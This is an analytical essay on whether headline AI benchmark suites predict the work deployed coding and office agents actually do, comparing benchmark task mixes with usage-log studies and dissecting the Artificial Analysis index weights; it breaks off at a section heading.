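# Benchmark coverage gaps: whether headline test suites predict the work that deployed AI agents do

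## Benchmarks, suites and the coverage problem

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The system receives a bug report and the project's code, then writes a change. The change succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and nothing else breaks. The share of successes is called the resolve rate. Launch announcements and rankings usually compare models by a single number like this, the headline score. The coverage problem is that a benchmark may contain little of the work a particular buyer has in mind, which makes it unclear how well the headline score predicts results on that work.

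Developers usually report results on a suite, or group, of benchmarks, covering mathematics, science questions and coding, for example. Some testers combine the results into a single number, called an index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so a model can get a score even when some benchmark results are missing. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of eight points, or four months, since January 2026. Readers can't tell from that gap alone which kinds of task account for it.

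An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a terminal, a file editor or a web service. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that supplies the tools, manages what the model sees and runs the steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together, and the harness can make a large difference. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) collected leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model's success rate ranged from 58.0% in one harness to 79.8% in another.

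Models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so 100,000 tokens is roughly 75,000 words. An agent's token count includes the files it opens and the output of the commands it runs.

Many coding agents work from implementation tickets, which are written requests for one code change each, such as "add a --json flag to the export command; output must match this schema". (A flag is an option typed after a command; a schema is a formal description of the fields the output must contain.) The agent finds the code behind the export command, looks at how the existing flags work, adds the new one, writes a test that checks the output against the schema, and runs the project's other tests. The ticket is well specified because it states both the wanted behaviour and how to check it. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts should independently reach the same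 verdict on whether an attempt passes. Without the schema, they might disagree on whether dates should be text or numbers, and an agent could fail for a reasonable guess.

### Who relies on the scores

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing*, interviewed 19 people in research, product and policy who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against it. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score was not enough to secure one. People in product and policy roles often found public benchmarks inadequate for making a final choice, and some built their own. In Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz describes a less cautious approach, in which managers choose the top-ranked model and order the whole team to use it, and nobody connects the later breakages with the switch. Mastykarz does not say how often this happens.

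AI labs also use capability scores to assess safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, and use tests for those capabilities to inform decisions about development and release. According to hugobowne's notes, Anthropic used the Epoch index method in safety-framework evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview. If a test suite omits an important kind of task, a lab may miss a dangerous skill, whereas a buyer loses time or money.

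### The argument in three steps

Suppose that nine in ten of a company's tickets look like the --json one, and that the company chooses its model from a suite of long debugging jobs, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The argument that it has chosen badly goes like this:

1. The suite's tasks differ from the workload, the mix of tasks that the company's agent actually gets.
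2. Models differ in how well they do on the two kinds of task, so that success or a lead on one does not carry over to the other.
3. So the suite's score, or its ranking, may mislead the company.

A suite that leaves out much of the work deployed agents do isn't necessarily irrelevant to that work. An employer who hires by a hard examination may get people who are also excellent at the easy parts of the job, even if the examination tests none of those parts.

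Suppose we sort all the tasks into kinds, and let *d* be model A's lead over model B on one kind, in percentage points. A's lead on the suite is the average of the *d*s, weighted by each kind's share of the suite. Its lead on the company's work is the average of the same *d*s, weighted by each kind's share of the workload. If A leads by five points on every kind, both averages are five, even if the suite contains no tickets. If A leads on every kind but by varying amounts, the suite still ranks the two models correctly but gives the wrong size for the lead. The ranking can flip only if A leads on some kinds and trails on others. A coverage gap is a kind of task with a large share of the workload and little or no share of the suite, and how much it distorts a comparison depends on *d* for that kind.

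(The score as a forecast of the success rate is more fragile than the ranking. If both models do far better on tickets than on the suite, the ranking may be fine while the percentage is useless as a prediction. binpord (2026), in *AI coding benchmarks*, warns against exactly this reading, in which 74% on SWE-bench becomes a promise to solve 74% of one's own tasks.)

So the second premise carries the weight, and there is some direct evidence for it. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, start from the observation that most of the model calls inside deployed agents are short and routine. They built 30 tool-using tasks in six tiers of rising difficulty and compared GPT-5 with gemma4:26b, a much cheaper open-weight model. Overall the two tied. By tier they did not always tie:

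| What the tier demands | gemma4:26b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, no tools | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| One tool call | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Two tools in sequence | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| Branching on an intermediate result | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| Combining several sources | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| Long planning under constraints | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| All 30 tasks | 60.0% | 59.6% |

A company whose agent makes single tool calls could use either model and would save money with the cheaper one. A company that needs long plans has a reason to prefer GPT-5, though at 10% it should probably deploy neither. Neither fact is visible in the tied overall scores. However, each tier has only five tasks, and the differences in the three middle rows below "one tool call" are within the noise. The 20-point difference in the top row comes from one task, on which the keyword-based grader rejected GPT-5's paraphrase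 of a passage. Karmakar and Chatterjee count this as a real failure because smaller models passed under the same grader, but it could as easily be a fault in the grading.

harryfloyd, in *The Marathon Gap*, has a case in which the order holds and the distance changes. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, came in behind only two Claude Opus models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-Marathon, which consists of multi-hour jobs, it solved 13% against 26% for Claude Opus 4.8. A buyer with multi-hour jobs would have gone wrong by trusting the first result. A buyer with --json tickets would have had less to fear from it, because the neglected tasks were the long ones.

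Alternatively, every candidate may handle the tickets well, in which case *d* is near zero on most of the workload and a model's lead on the suite matters very little. Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* reports a test of three Claude models on 36 tasks from the company's own code. All three did the routine recommendation-logic tasks almost perfectly and separated on harder ones. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 22 tasks at $3.91 a run, and Opus 4.8 resolved 21 at $8.92. With one run per task, a one-task difference doesn't show which model is better, but Opus cost more than twice as much per run. A company with mostly routine work could therefore overpay if it chose a model for its lead on a suite.

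Tasks that begin with short requests can still be hard. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports on ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday office tasks that begin with short requests in realistic workspaces of emails, spreadsheets and receipts. Agents with leading models failed to complete about four in ten of these tasks.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report evidence against the second premise in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Across 53 models, they found that rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability. Their benchmarks were all single-turn, with no agents, so the finding can't settle whether the premise holds for tickets. But it is hard to reconcile with Mastykarz's claim that a benchmark score carries no information about tasks outside the benchmark. Mastykarz's own recommendation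 to use scores to weed out weak models doesn't quite fit that claim either.

People disagree about whether benchmark tasks are harder or simpler than everyday software work. binpord holds that SWE-bench leans towards hard tasks, while daily work contains many more simple ones. Epoch AI describes the bugs in SWE-bench Verified as mostly simple. MarginLab says in *The State of AI Coding Assistants* that most software work is vague and sprawling, so it leaves short, self-contained benchmarks out of its comparison. If MarginLab is right about a given company, a suite of hard problems in large codebases is closer to that company's work than one made up of small, well-defined tasks.

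At least one analyst firm openly advocates this conclusion. Signal65 (2026), which has its own benchmark of business tasks, tells readers that its rankings "will not match rankings elsewhere" and that a smaller model can come first. However, a firm that sells a distinctive benchmark has reason to stress how its rankings differ, and disagreement between two rankings does not show which suits a particular buyer.

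### Leaked answers, broken tests and saturation

Communications of the ACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* asks five separate questions about a suite: whether it represents the work, whether it leaves models room to improve, whether models have already seen the answers, whether it is cheap to run and whether the scoring is sound. Critics of benchmarks often conflate the first, coverage, with the others, though a suite can pass any one of these tests and fail the rest.

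A benchmark built entirely from public-project tickets like the --json one would cover the company's workload very well. But the finished code for each ticket is also public, and a model trained on it may reproduce the answer from memory. This is contamination, and using fresh tickets of the same kind fixes it. The tests may also be broken. For example, a hidden test might require a function name that the ticket never mentions. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro have faults of this general sort, and the fix is to repair or drop those tasks. Neither fix changes what kinds of task a benchmark contains, so a competition mathematics suite would still contain no tickets even if its questions were secret and its grading flawless.

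Saturation differs from the other problems because its usual remedy can make coverage worse. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Developers respond by writing harder tasks, and binpord gives the reason: a test that every model passes is not very informative. That is true for ranking models, but a company whose workload is full of tasks that models now pass would still like to know that they pass them, how reliably, and at what price, and each round of harder tasks removes a little more of that information.

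A test suite can also fail to detect improvements. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review company, saw little of Claude Opus 4.5's improvement on its test of single-attempt coding tasks, because the gains were on longer and more complex work. Qodo built a new agentic test to close this coverage gap.

### The gap between benchmark and deployment

Psychologists faced this problem with their own tests long ago, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies their terms to language models. A test has content validity if its tasks represent all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. A benchmark has a coverage gap when it lacks content validity for a particular workload. The second premise raises the question of whether such a gap also undermines predictive validity.

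Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark's tasks as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, so it matters how the sample is drawn. Their example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it doesn't predict well how the model handles large numbers. In their review of 445 benchmark papers, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their tasks solely from readily available datasets.

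Even a perfect sample of tasks would leave other differences between the test and the job. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, write of a "benchmark-deployment validity gap of an unknown size", which is broader than a coverage gap. It includes differences in the harness, since the company's agent may have different tools and instructions from the one on the leaderboard. It also includes differences in the standard of success. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often did what it should but could not be merged as it was, because of inadequate tests, formatting or poor quality. A reviewer might likewise send back our --json change even if it matched the schema and passed every automatic check.

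Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of 456,000 code changes by agents in public projects, in which maintainers accepted between 35% and 64% of them, while headline scores on SWE-bench Verified exceeded 70%. The difference does not measure the size of the validity gap, because the two figures cover different tasks and mixes of agents, and a maintainer can reject good code when the project no longer wants the feature.

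## Describing what deployed agents are asked to do

How much a coverage gap distorts a comparison depends on how common the missing tasks are in the workload, so an evaluator needs each kind of task's share. The agent's usage logs are the obvious place to look, but a log is just a pile of conversations until somebody sorts it. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, set out a procedure based on their own work at JetBrains, a company that makes programming editors. It goes roughly like this:

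1. Decide whose requests to describe: which users, which product, which sessions and which dates.
2. Draw a sample of whole sessions, a session being one conversation between a user and the agent. Keep the user's messages and drop the code and the agent's replies, which the later steps don't need and which may be private.
3. Write a list of request types with definitions, and have a language model give each message a type.
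4. Check the labels. If they are unreliable, revise the definitions and label again before counting anything.
5. Count the types, the number of messages in each session, and how often each type follows each other type.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a --json flag, then asks why the export skips archived records, then tells the agent to run the tests. The evaluator would record a feature request, a request for an explanation and a command, but a benchmark built from tickets would contain only the feature request.

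Researchers usually need several attempts to settle on a list of categories. For *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled and reviewed messages in four rounds, and the number of categories they had to add or substantially change fell from nine to five, then one, then none. They also had to remove 3,512 duplicate files. One developer had saved so many backup copies that 444 real sessions looked like 2,474, which would have given that person's habits a great deal of weight.

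Describing the order of requests requires the largest sample. Slinko and colleagues count about 200 possible steps from one type of request to another, most of them rare. They recommend resampling whole sessions many times to check whether the results are stable, then collecting more sessions or merging types if they aren't. Resampling single messages would make the results look more stable than they are, because messages in the same session resemble each other. In Tang and colleagues' data, every type of request was at least 1.8 times as likely right after a request of the same type as it was overall.

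### What JetBrains users asked for

Slinko and colleagues collected 4,782 sessions, containing about 14,000 user messages, from people doing everyday work in JetBrains editors. An open-weight model, Gemma 4-31B, classified each message as one of 16 types, such as bug fix, new feature, planning, code review or running a command. Just over half of the sessions (50.9%) had a single message, 33% had at least three, and roughly a tenth had eight or more.

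The same model sorted the tasks in SWE-bench Pro by the same definitions, so the two mixes are directly comparable. New features made up 54.7% of the benchmark's tasks and bug fixes 39.1%, or 93.8% together. In the JetBrains sessions with at least three messages, they made up 18.9% and 25.9% of messages, or 44.8% together. Developers used the other messages for things the benchmark hardly contains, such as general programming questions (9.7%) and questions about how the project's own code works (6.1%). They also switched between types within a session, which might open with a feature request and move on to a question, some planning and a review.

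However, these figures describe only a third of the sessions. Slinko and colleagues chose the long ones because they were studying interactive agents, and they say that including the rest would give different results. Like a SWE-bench Pro task, a one-message session consists of a single request, after which the agent works alone. Its content may also be closer to the benchmark's. In Tang and colleagues' data, requests to build something new made up 12.8% of messages in sessions of up to three messages, against 4.7% in longer ones. Short sessions also had more requests for documentation, which SWE-bench Pro mostly lacks, so the match is far from perfect. Even so, single-request benchmarks may suit half of the JetBrains sessions reasonably well.

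One-message sessions make up 51% of sessions but only about 17% of messages, so their share of the workload depends on whether we count sessions or messages. The long sessions contain roughly 70% of the messages.

Neither count measures how much work the agent does. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) found that requests to write or change code took agents 6.3 minutes on average, against 3.5 minutes for requests to explain or test it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, found that the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be work that would take an experienced person over an hour. A count of messages gives "add a --json flag" and "thanks, now run the tests" the same weight. It therefore probably understates the share of the agent's effort that goes into features and bug fixes, and so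 overstates how much SWE-bench Pro differs from the work agents do. Weighting requests by time or cost makes sense for a company worried about its bill, but counting messages makes more sense if it is more worried about developers getting bad answers.

### Whether the labels are good enough

All these shares depend on how a language model labeled short and often cryptic messages. To check consistency, Slinko and colleagues had three models label the same 100 sessions. Pairs of models agreed on between 73.7% and 79.2% of labels, averaging 76.1%, but models can agree on a wrong label. Slinko and colleagues reviewed samples by hand while writing the definitions, but had no set of human labels to score the models against.

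In Baumann and colleagues' study, two people independently labelled 90 messages by type and agreed on 75.6% of them. After they settled their disagreements, the best model matched the agreed labels on 76% of messages. So the models aren't obviously worse at this than people. The categories overlap. For example, "the tests fail after your change" could be a bug report, a request to investigate or a request about tests.

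Some of the disagreement comes from allowing only one label per message. Tang and colleagues allowed several, and 30% of messages got more than one. They also showed the model the previous exchange, which helps it label messages like "still gray". On a sample of 400 messages, their two human labellers reached a kappa of 0.669, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed labels and false ones, was 0.802.

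Another check is to compare labels with data the software records automatically. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model sorted about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code by their main activity. More than 90% of the sessions it labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This comparison is an easy way to find gross errors, but it can't distinguish a bug fix from a new feature, since both change code.

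I think labels of this quality are good enough to support the main JetBrains finding. Even if 25% of the labels in the long sessions were wrong, and every wrong one should have been "bug fix" or "new feature", the true share of those two types would be about 70%, still well below SWE-bench Pro's 93.8%. The labels are much less useful for measuring small differences. A rise in explanations from 6% of requests in one quarter to 8% in the next, for example, would not be a good reason to redesign a suite.

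### Why the mix differs between products

Companies without their own logs can turn to public collections of sessions. SWE-chat, which Baumann and colleagues maintain, has almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages as of September 2026. They come from open-source developers who installed Entire.io, a tool that saves agent sessions alongside the code. *Programming by Chat* covers 11,579 sessions and 74,998 messages from 899 developers using the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Those developers used SpecStory, a tool that exports chats as files, and the files ended up in their public projects. Researchers reuse both collections, so two papers that agree may be describing the same developers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), for instance, merges SWE-chat with a newer crawl of SpecStory files into 20,574 sessions.

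The published shares look very different from one source to the next:

| Source | What it counts | New code | Fixing faults | Understanding code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Tasks | 54.7% | 39.1% | At most 6.2% |
| Slinko and colleagues | Messages in long sessions | 18.9% | 25.9% | 6.1% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Messages | 12.1% | 12.1% | 18.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Messages | 5.9% | 24.0% | 8.2% |
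| Anthropic | Sessions | 25% | 26% | 14%, including planning |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definitions. Tang and colleagues have a separate category for adjusting existing or in-progress code, which accounts for another 24.8% of messages. JetBrains would probably count some of those as new features. Baumann and colleagues report that understanding code is the most common specific request, but their list has no category for planning or for running commands, and 31.5% of messages were classified as "other".

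To get around this, Slinko and colleagues ran their own labelling on 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections: SWE-chat, the SpecStory files and DataClaw, a set of sessions that developers chose to share. The differences remained. The SpecStory sessions were closest to the JetBrains ones but had more planning. Running commands dominated DataClaw, while commands and planning together dominated SWE-chat. Sessions also differed in length, with at least three messages in 33% of those at JetBrains, 52% in SpecStory, 59% in DataClaw and 70% in SWE-chat.

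Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single mix of requests is realistic for everyone, and that benchmark makers should say whose work their benchmark represents. They then rebuild SWE-bench Pro to resemble their own long sessions. The evidence supports the first conclusion well, since four groups of developers using coding agents produced four different mixes under the same labels. It doesn't show that the differences would change anyone's choice of model. That would also require models to have different strengths on different types of request, which can't be determined from a log of user messages.

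If a company has no logs, they suggest using the closest public collection for now and saying so. This seems better than guessing, as long as the company replaces that collection with its own logs once its agent has been running for a while.

### Agents outside software

Software is still the largest single use of agents, but they have many others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's programming interface. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field, such as customer service, sales or finance, accounted for more than a few percent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a similar result from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, where programming accounted for 58% of tokens.

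Both figures probably overstate software's share of the jobs people give to agents. A coding agent may edit files and run tests dozens of times for one request, while an agent that books a table needs only a few actions. Anthropic points out this bias in its own sample but can't correct for it by counting jobs, because it can't join separate tool calls into sessions.

Products aimed at office workers have a different mix of uses. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), a post about its agent for non-coding work, reports that roughly half of usage was "the work around the work", meaning tasks that are part of many jobs but rarely anyone's main responsibility. Smaller categories included sales operations (4%), personal assistance (3.8%) and meeting analysis (1.8%), according to The Decoder. An evaluator can use these categories to decide which subjects to cover, but can learn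 little from them about the tasks themselves, since "sales operations" could mean correcting one customer record or reconciling a year of orders.

OpenAI designed Codex for programming, but it has been gaining users faster outside software than inside it. Johnston and colleagues sorted requests to Codex by the result the user wanted, not by the tools the agent used. This matters for office work because an agent may write a script when the user only wanted a tidy spreadsheet. Engineering tasks were still the most common, but workers in sales, marketing and recruiting often used Codex to produce documents and similar material.

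The same study shows how a few heavy users can distort a count. Among legal staff at OpenAI's business customers, the average person got 1.9% of their AI output from Codex and the rest from ChatGPT. But Codex produced 17.6% of the group's total output, because the few who used it used it heavily. For their task shares, Johnston and colleagues calculate each user's mix first and then average across users, so that one heavy user can't dominate the result. An evaluator should do the same to learn what a typical employee needs, but add up the totals to learn where the money goes.

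### What the logs leave out

People ask an agent for what they think it can do. If it botches a few spreadsheets, staff stop sending it spreadsheets, and six months later the log has no spreadsheet requests, even if staff still need that work done. An evaluator who treats the log as a record of what staff need will then give no credit to a new model that handles spreadsheets well. It's worth asking staff which tasks they have stopped giving the agent.

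Statistics about human jobs can help too, since they include work that nobody has given to an agent yet. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares 72,342 benchmark tasks with employment across 1,016 US occupations, and reports that agent development centres on programming while most human work is in other areas.

Requests also change as users gain experience and models improve. Anthropic (2026) found that experienced Claude users attempt more valuable tasks than newcomers. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated those hours from the text of the requests. Because one such request in a month is enough for a user to count, most requests may still be short. But a company that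 described its workload in December would have had little reason to test day-long jobs.

The agent's own mistakes also add requests to the log. Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of messages. Some of the "bug fixes" in a log are therefore requests to repair something the agent has just broken, and a better agent would receive fewer of them. Improvements in the agent might partly explain why fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, but Anthropic's figures can't separate that explanation from a change in who uses the product or what they build with it. The mix of tasks changed within six months, so a description of a workload should include the date of its data.

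Each product also attracts different users and requests. According to The Decoder, developers build and debug software in Claude Code, then switch to Cowork for the communication around it, so neither log covers a developer's whole day. Public collections lean towards enthusiasts. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the project that makes the logging tool, and two thirds of the projects in *Programming by Chat* have a single contributor. The logging tool saves a session only when the user commits some code, so SWE-chat also misses the sessions evaluators would most like to see, in which the user gave up and discarded all the agent's work.

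Finally, most of these studies cover people talking to an agent. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use from its Claude Code study, though it says such use is a substantial share of activity. An agent that works unattended on tickets from a queue gets one message per job, so the JetBrains findings about long conversations hardly apply to it, and the tickets are a better record of its workload than any chat log. Single-request benchmarks already match this format, so an evaluator can start by comparing the benchmark tasks with the tickets.

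## Finding out what a headline suite contains

To compare tickets with benchmark tasks, an evaluator has to find out what the benchmark tasks are. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a good suite to take apart because the company publishes its weights, task counts and run settings. According to VentureBeat, developers and corporate buyers watch its rankings closely. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. (A turn is one round in which the agent acts and sees the result.)

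| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Turn limit for agents | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for long business projects | 91 | 500 | 15% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 132 | 500 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research workflows in a terminal | 70 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does software, security and other work in a terminal | 66 | 500 | 10% |
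| AutomationBench-AA | Runs workflows across simulated business apps | 657 | 50 | 5% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions or declines to | 3,000 | | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers expert-level exam questions | 1,000 | | 10% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | | 10% |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 100 | | 5% |

The first five benchmarks consist of agent tasks and carry 60% of the weight. (Including CritPt would make it 70%, since models can now run code while solving its problems, but each task is still a physics question with a checkable answer.) Physics, exam questions and factual recall make up 35% of the suite, and coding and terminal work make up another 40%. But AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, with 20% between them, test office work, so the complaint that headline suites test only logic, knowledge and code is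 partly out of date. An AA-Briefcase project runs over several simulated weeks, and the agent has to find what it needs among thousands of emails, spreadsheets, transcripts and other files.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also advertises a separate 60% figure, which is the share of the index with private test sets or held-out answers. Only 35 points of weight belong to both groups.

The weights matter much more than the task counts. Agent tasks are only about a fifth of the 5,156 tasks and questions in the index. AutomationBench-AA has nearly two thirds of those agent tasks but only a twelfth of the weight given to agent tasks. One task in Terminal-Bench-Science affects the index as much as 28 tasks in AutomationBench-AA.

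### Looking for short tickets and brief jobs

Nothing in the index closely matches the --json ticket. FrontierCode 2.0 comes nearest, since each task is one change to a real project. It also judges success more as a company would than SWE-bench does. Maintainers of the projects helped write the criteria for whether they would merge a change, and a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. This addresses much of the problem METR found, where code worked but wasn't fit to merge as it was.

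FrontierCode's tasks are less like well-specified tickets. *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, kept the task descriptions to a third of the length of SWE-bench Pro's and expects the agent to infer what the maintainer wants. In version 2.0, Cognition broadened the mix of projects and added security patches and performance work to better reflect real coding, but the changes are also typically bigger. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions touch 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

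AutomationBench-AA is the nearest match for brief tool-using jobs. Its agents work through the programming interfaces of simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. They have at most 50 turns, while the other agent benchmarks allow 500 or more, though a task with a 500-turn limit may take only 20. Brief jobs can still be difficult. In September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of the workflows. But the benchmark makes up only 5% of the index, so a model that gained 20 points on it would gain one point on the index.

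The index no longer includes any conversation with a user. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue of the company's tests, tags several of them "User Interaction", but none of the nine tests in the index has that tag. The instructions for AA-Briefcase tell the agent that it can't interact with the user during the task. Tests without conversation match the work of an agent that takes tickets from a queue, but not the half of JetBrains sessions that have more than one message.

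The launch results for version 5.0, in October, suggest that these gaps could affect which model a company would choose. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index at 58 but led only three of the nine benchmarks, and five other models led the remaining six. Gemini 4 Argon led AutomationBench-AA, although it was eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the index. A company with many short office workflows would have had good reason to try Gemini first, though a lead on one benchmark can be small enough to be noise.

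The weights also explain much of the distance between open-weight and closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had announced but not yet released its weights, scored 46, or 12 points behind Opus 5.5. On three of the benchmarks, the two models compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 31 × 0.10 = 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 25 × 0.15 = 3.8 |
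| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 16 × 0.10 = 1.6 |

Exam questions, scientific workflows and physics therefore account for about 8.5 of the 12 points, although they carry only 35% of the weight. On the other 65%, Kimi trailed by about five points on average, and it scored higher than any other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A company that does no science could reasonably treat the gap between the two models as much smaller than 12 points.

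### How the index changed during 2026

The company changed the index five times between January and the end of October, not counting small repairs to the grading:

| Version | Weight on agent tasks | Main removals | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | At least 25% | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1, June | 50% | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
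| 4.2, September | 40% | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3, September | 40% | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0, October | 60% | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond |

The usual reason for removing a benchmark was saturation. VentureBeat reports that the changes in version 4.0 lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, which left models room to improve. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench because it was saturated, and described the whole update as a shift towards agents. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September.

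Another reason was to stop labs from gaming public tests. With version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight on private, held-out tests to 40%, and it has raised that share twice since. It removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR in version 5.0 without giving separate reasons in the announcement, but all three had public test sets, so the shift to private tests was probably part of the reason.

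Agent tasks made up more of the index in October than in June, but they shifted from office work and customer service toward coding and terminal work. In June, office work and customer service made up 34% of the index (GDPval-AA at 20% and τ³-Banking, which simulates customer support at a bank, at 14%). By October, their combined share had fallen to 20%, while agent tasks in coding and the terminal had risen to 40%, from 16% for terminal tasks in June. This makes the index a worse match for a company whose agents answer customers or prepare documents.

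The limits on the agent tasks have also increased. Terminal-Bench Hard allowed up to 100 rounds of planning and action and a total of one million input tokens per attempt. Terminal-Bench 2.1 allowed 250 rounds with no token limit, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows 500 steps. The limit for GDPval-AA went from 100 turns to 250. Higher limits make room for longer jobs, but they are also partly just good testing practice, since a tight limit can fail an agent that would otherwise have finished.

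### What harder replacements leave out

Replacing saturated tests with harder ones can remove easier everyday work from a suite, but the January removals are a poor example. MMLU-Pro consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, AIME 2025 of 30 competition mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench of programming-contest puzzles, so a company with --json tickets lost little when they were removed.

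IFBench was a more relevant loss. It has 294 prompts with exact requirements for the output, and a program checks whether the answer meets them. This is similar to the part of the --json ticket that requires the output to match a schema. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models, so an evaluator can look up the results, but those results no longer affect the headline score.

CritPt is the clearest case of a suite dropping problems that models already solve. Seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis now counts only the other 40 towards its index. Opus 5.5 scored 61% on those 40. If it solves the 30 easier problems every time, its score on the full set would be about 78%. A company that filtered its own tickets by the same rule would discard every ticket that all its candidate models handle reliably, which could be most of the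 workload.

A harder replacement can also make models look much less alike. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports results for its own model, SWE-2, and several others on an old and a new version of Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
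| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

The best and worst of these six models are 4.5 points apart on the older tasks and almost 38 points apart on the newer ones. A company whose work resembles the older tasks could choose among the six mostly on price, and a suite with only the newer tasks would make some models that are adequate for that work look weak. SWE-2's first place on the older version means little, since it leads GPT-6 Astra by about three tasks out of 89. Contamination may also have raised all the older scores, since the tasks had been public for some time.

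Cognition's two versions of FrontierCode show a similar pattern. Six models scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1, and between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0. SWE-2 fell from third to last. Stricter grading may explain part of the drop, since Cognition raised the standard for merging when it enlarged the tasks.

The old suites mixed ordinary work with unusual tasks. Terminal-Bench Hard had tasks named "configure-git-webserver" and "organization-json-generator", but also "make-doom-for-mips" and "run-pdp11-code". The current version has "uefi-bootkit" and "live-database-cutover" next to "react-lead-form" and "payments-pipeline-fix". Names are only a rough guide to what a task involves, so an evaluator should read the task files where they are public.

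### The index for coding agents

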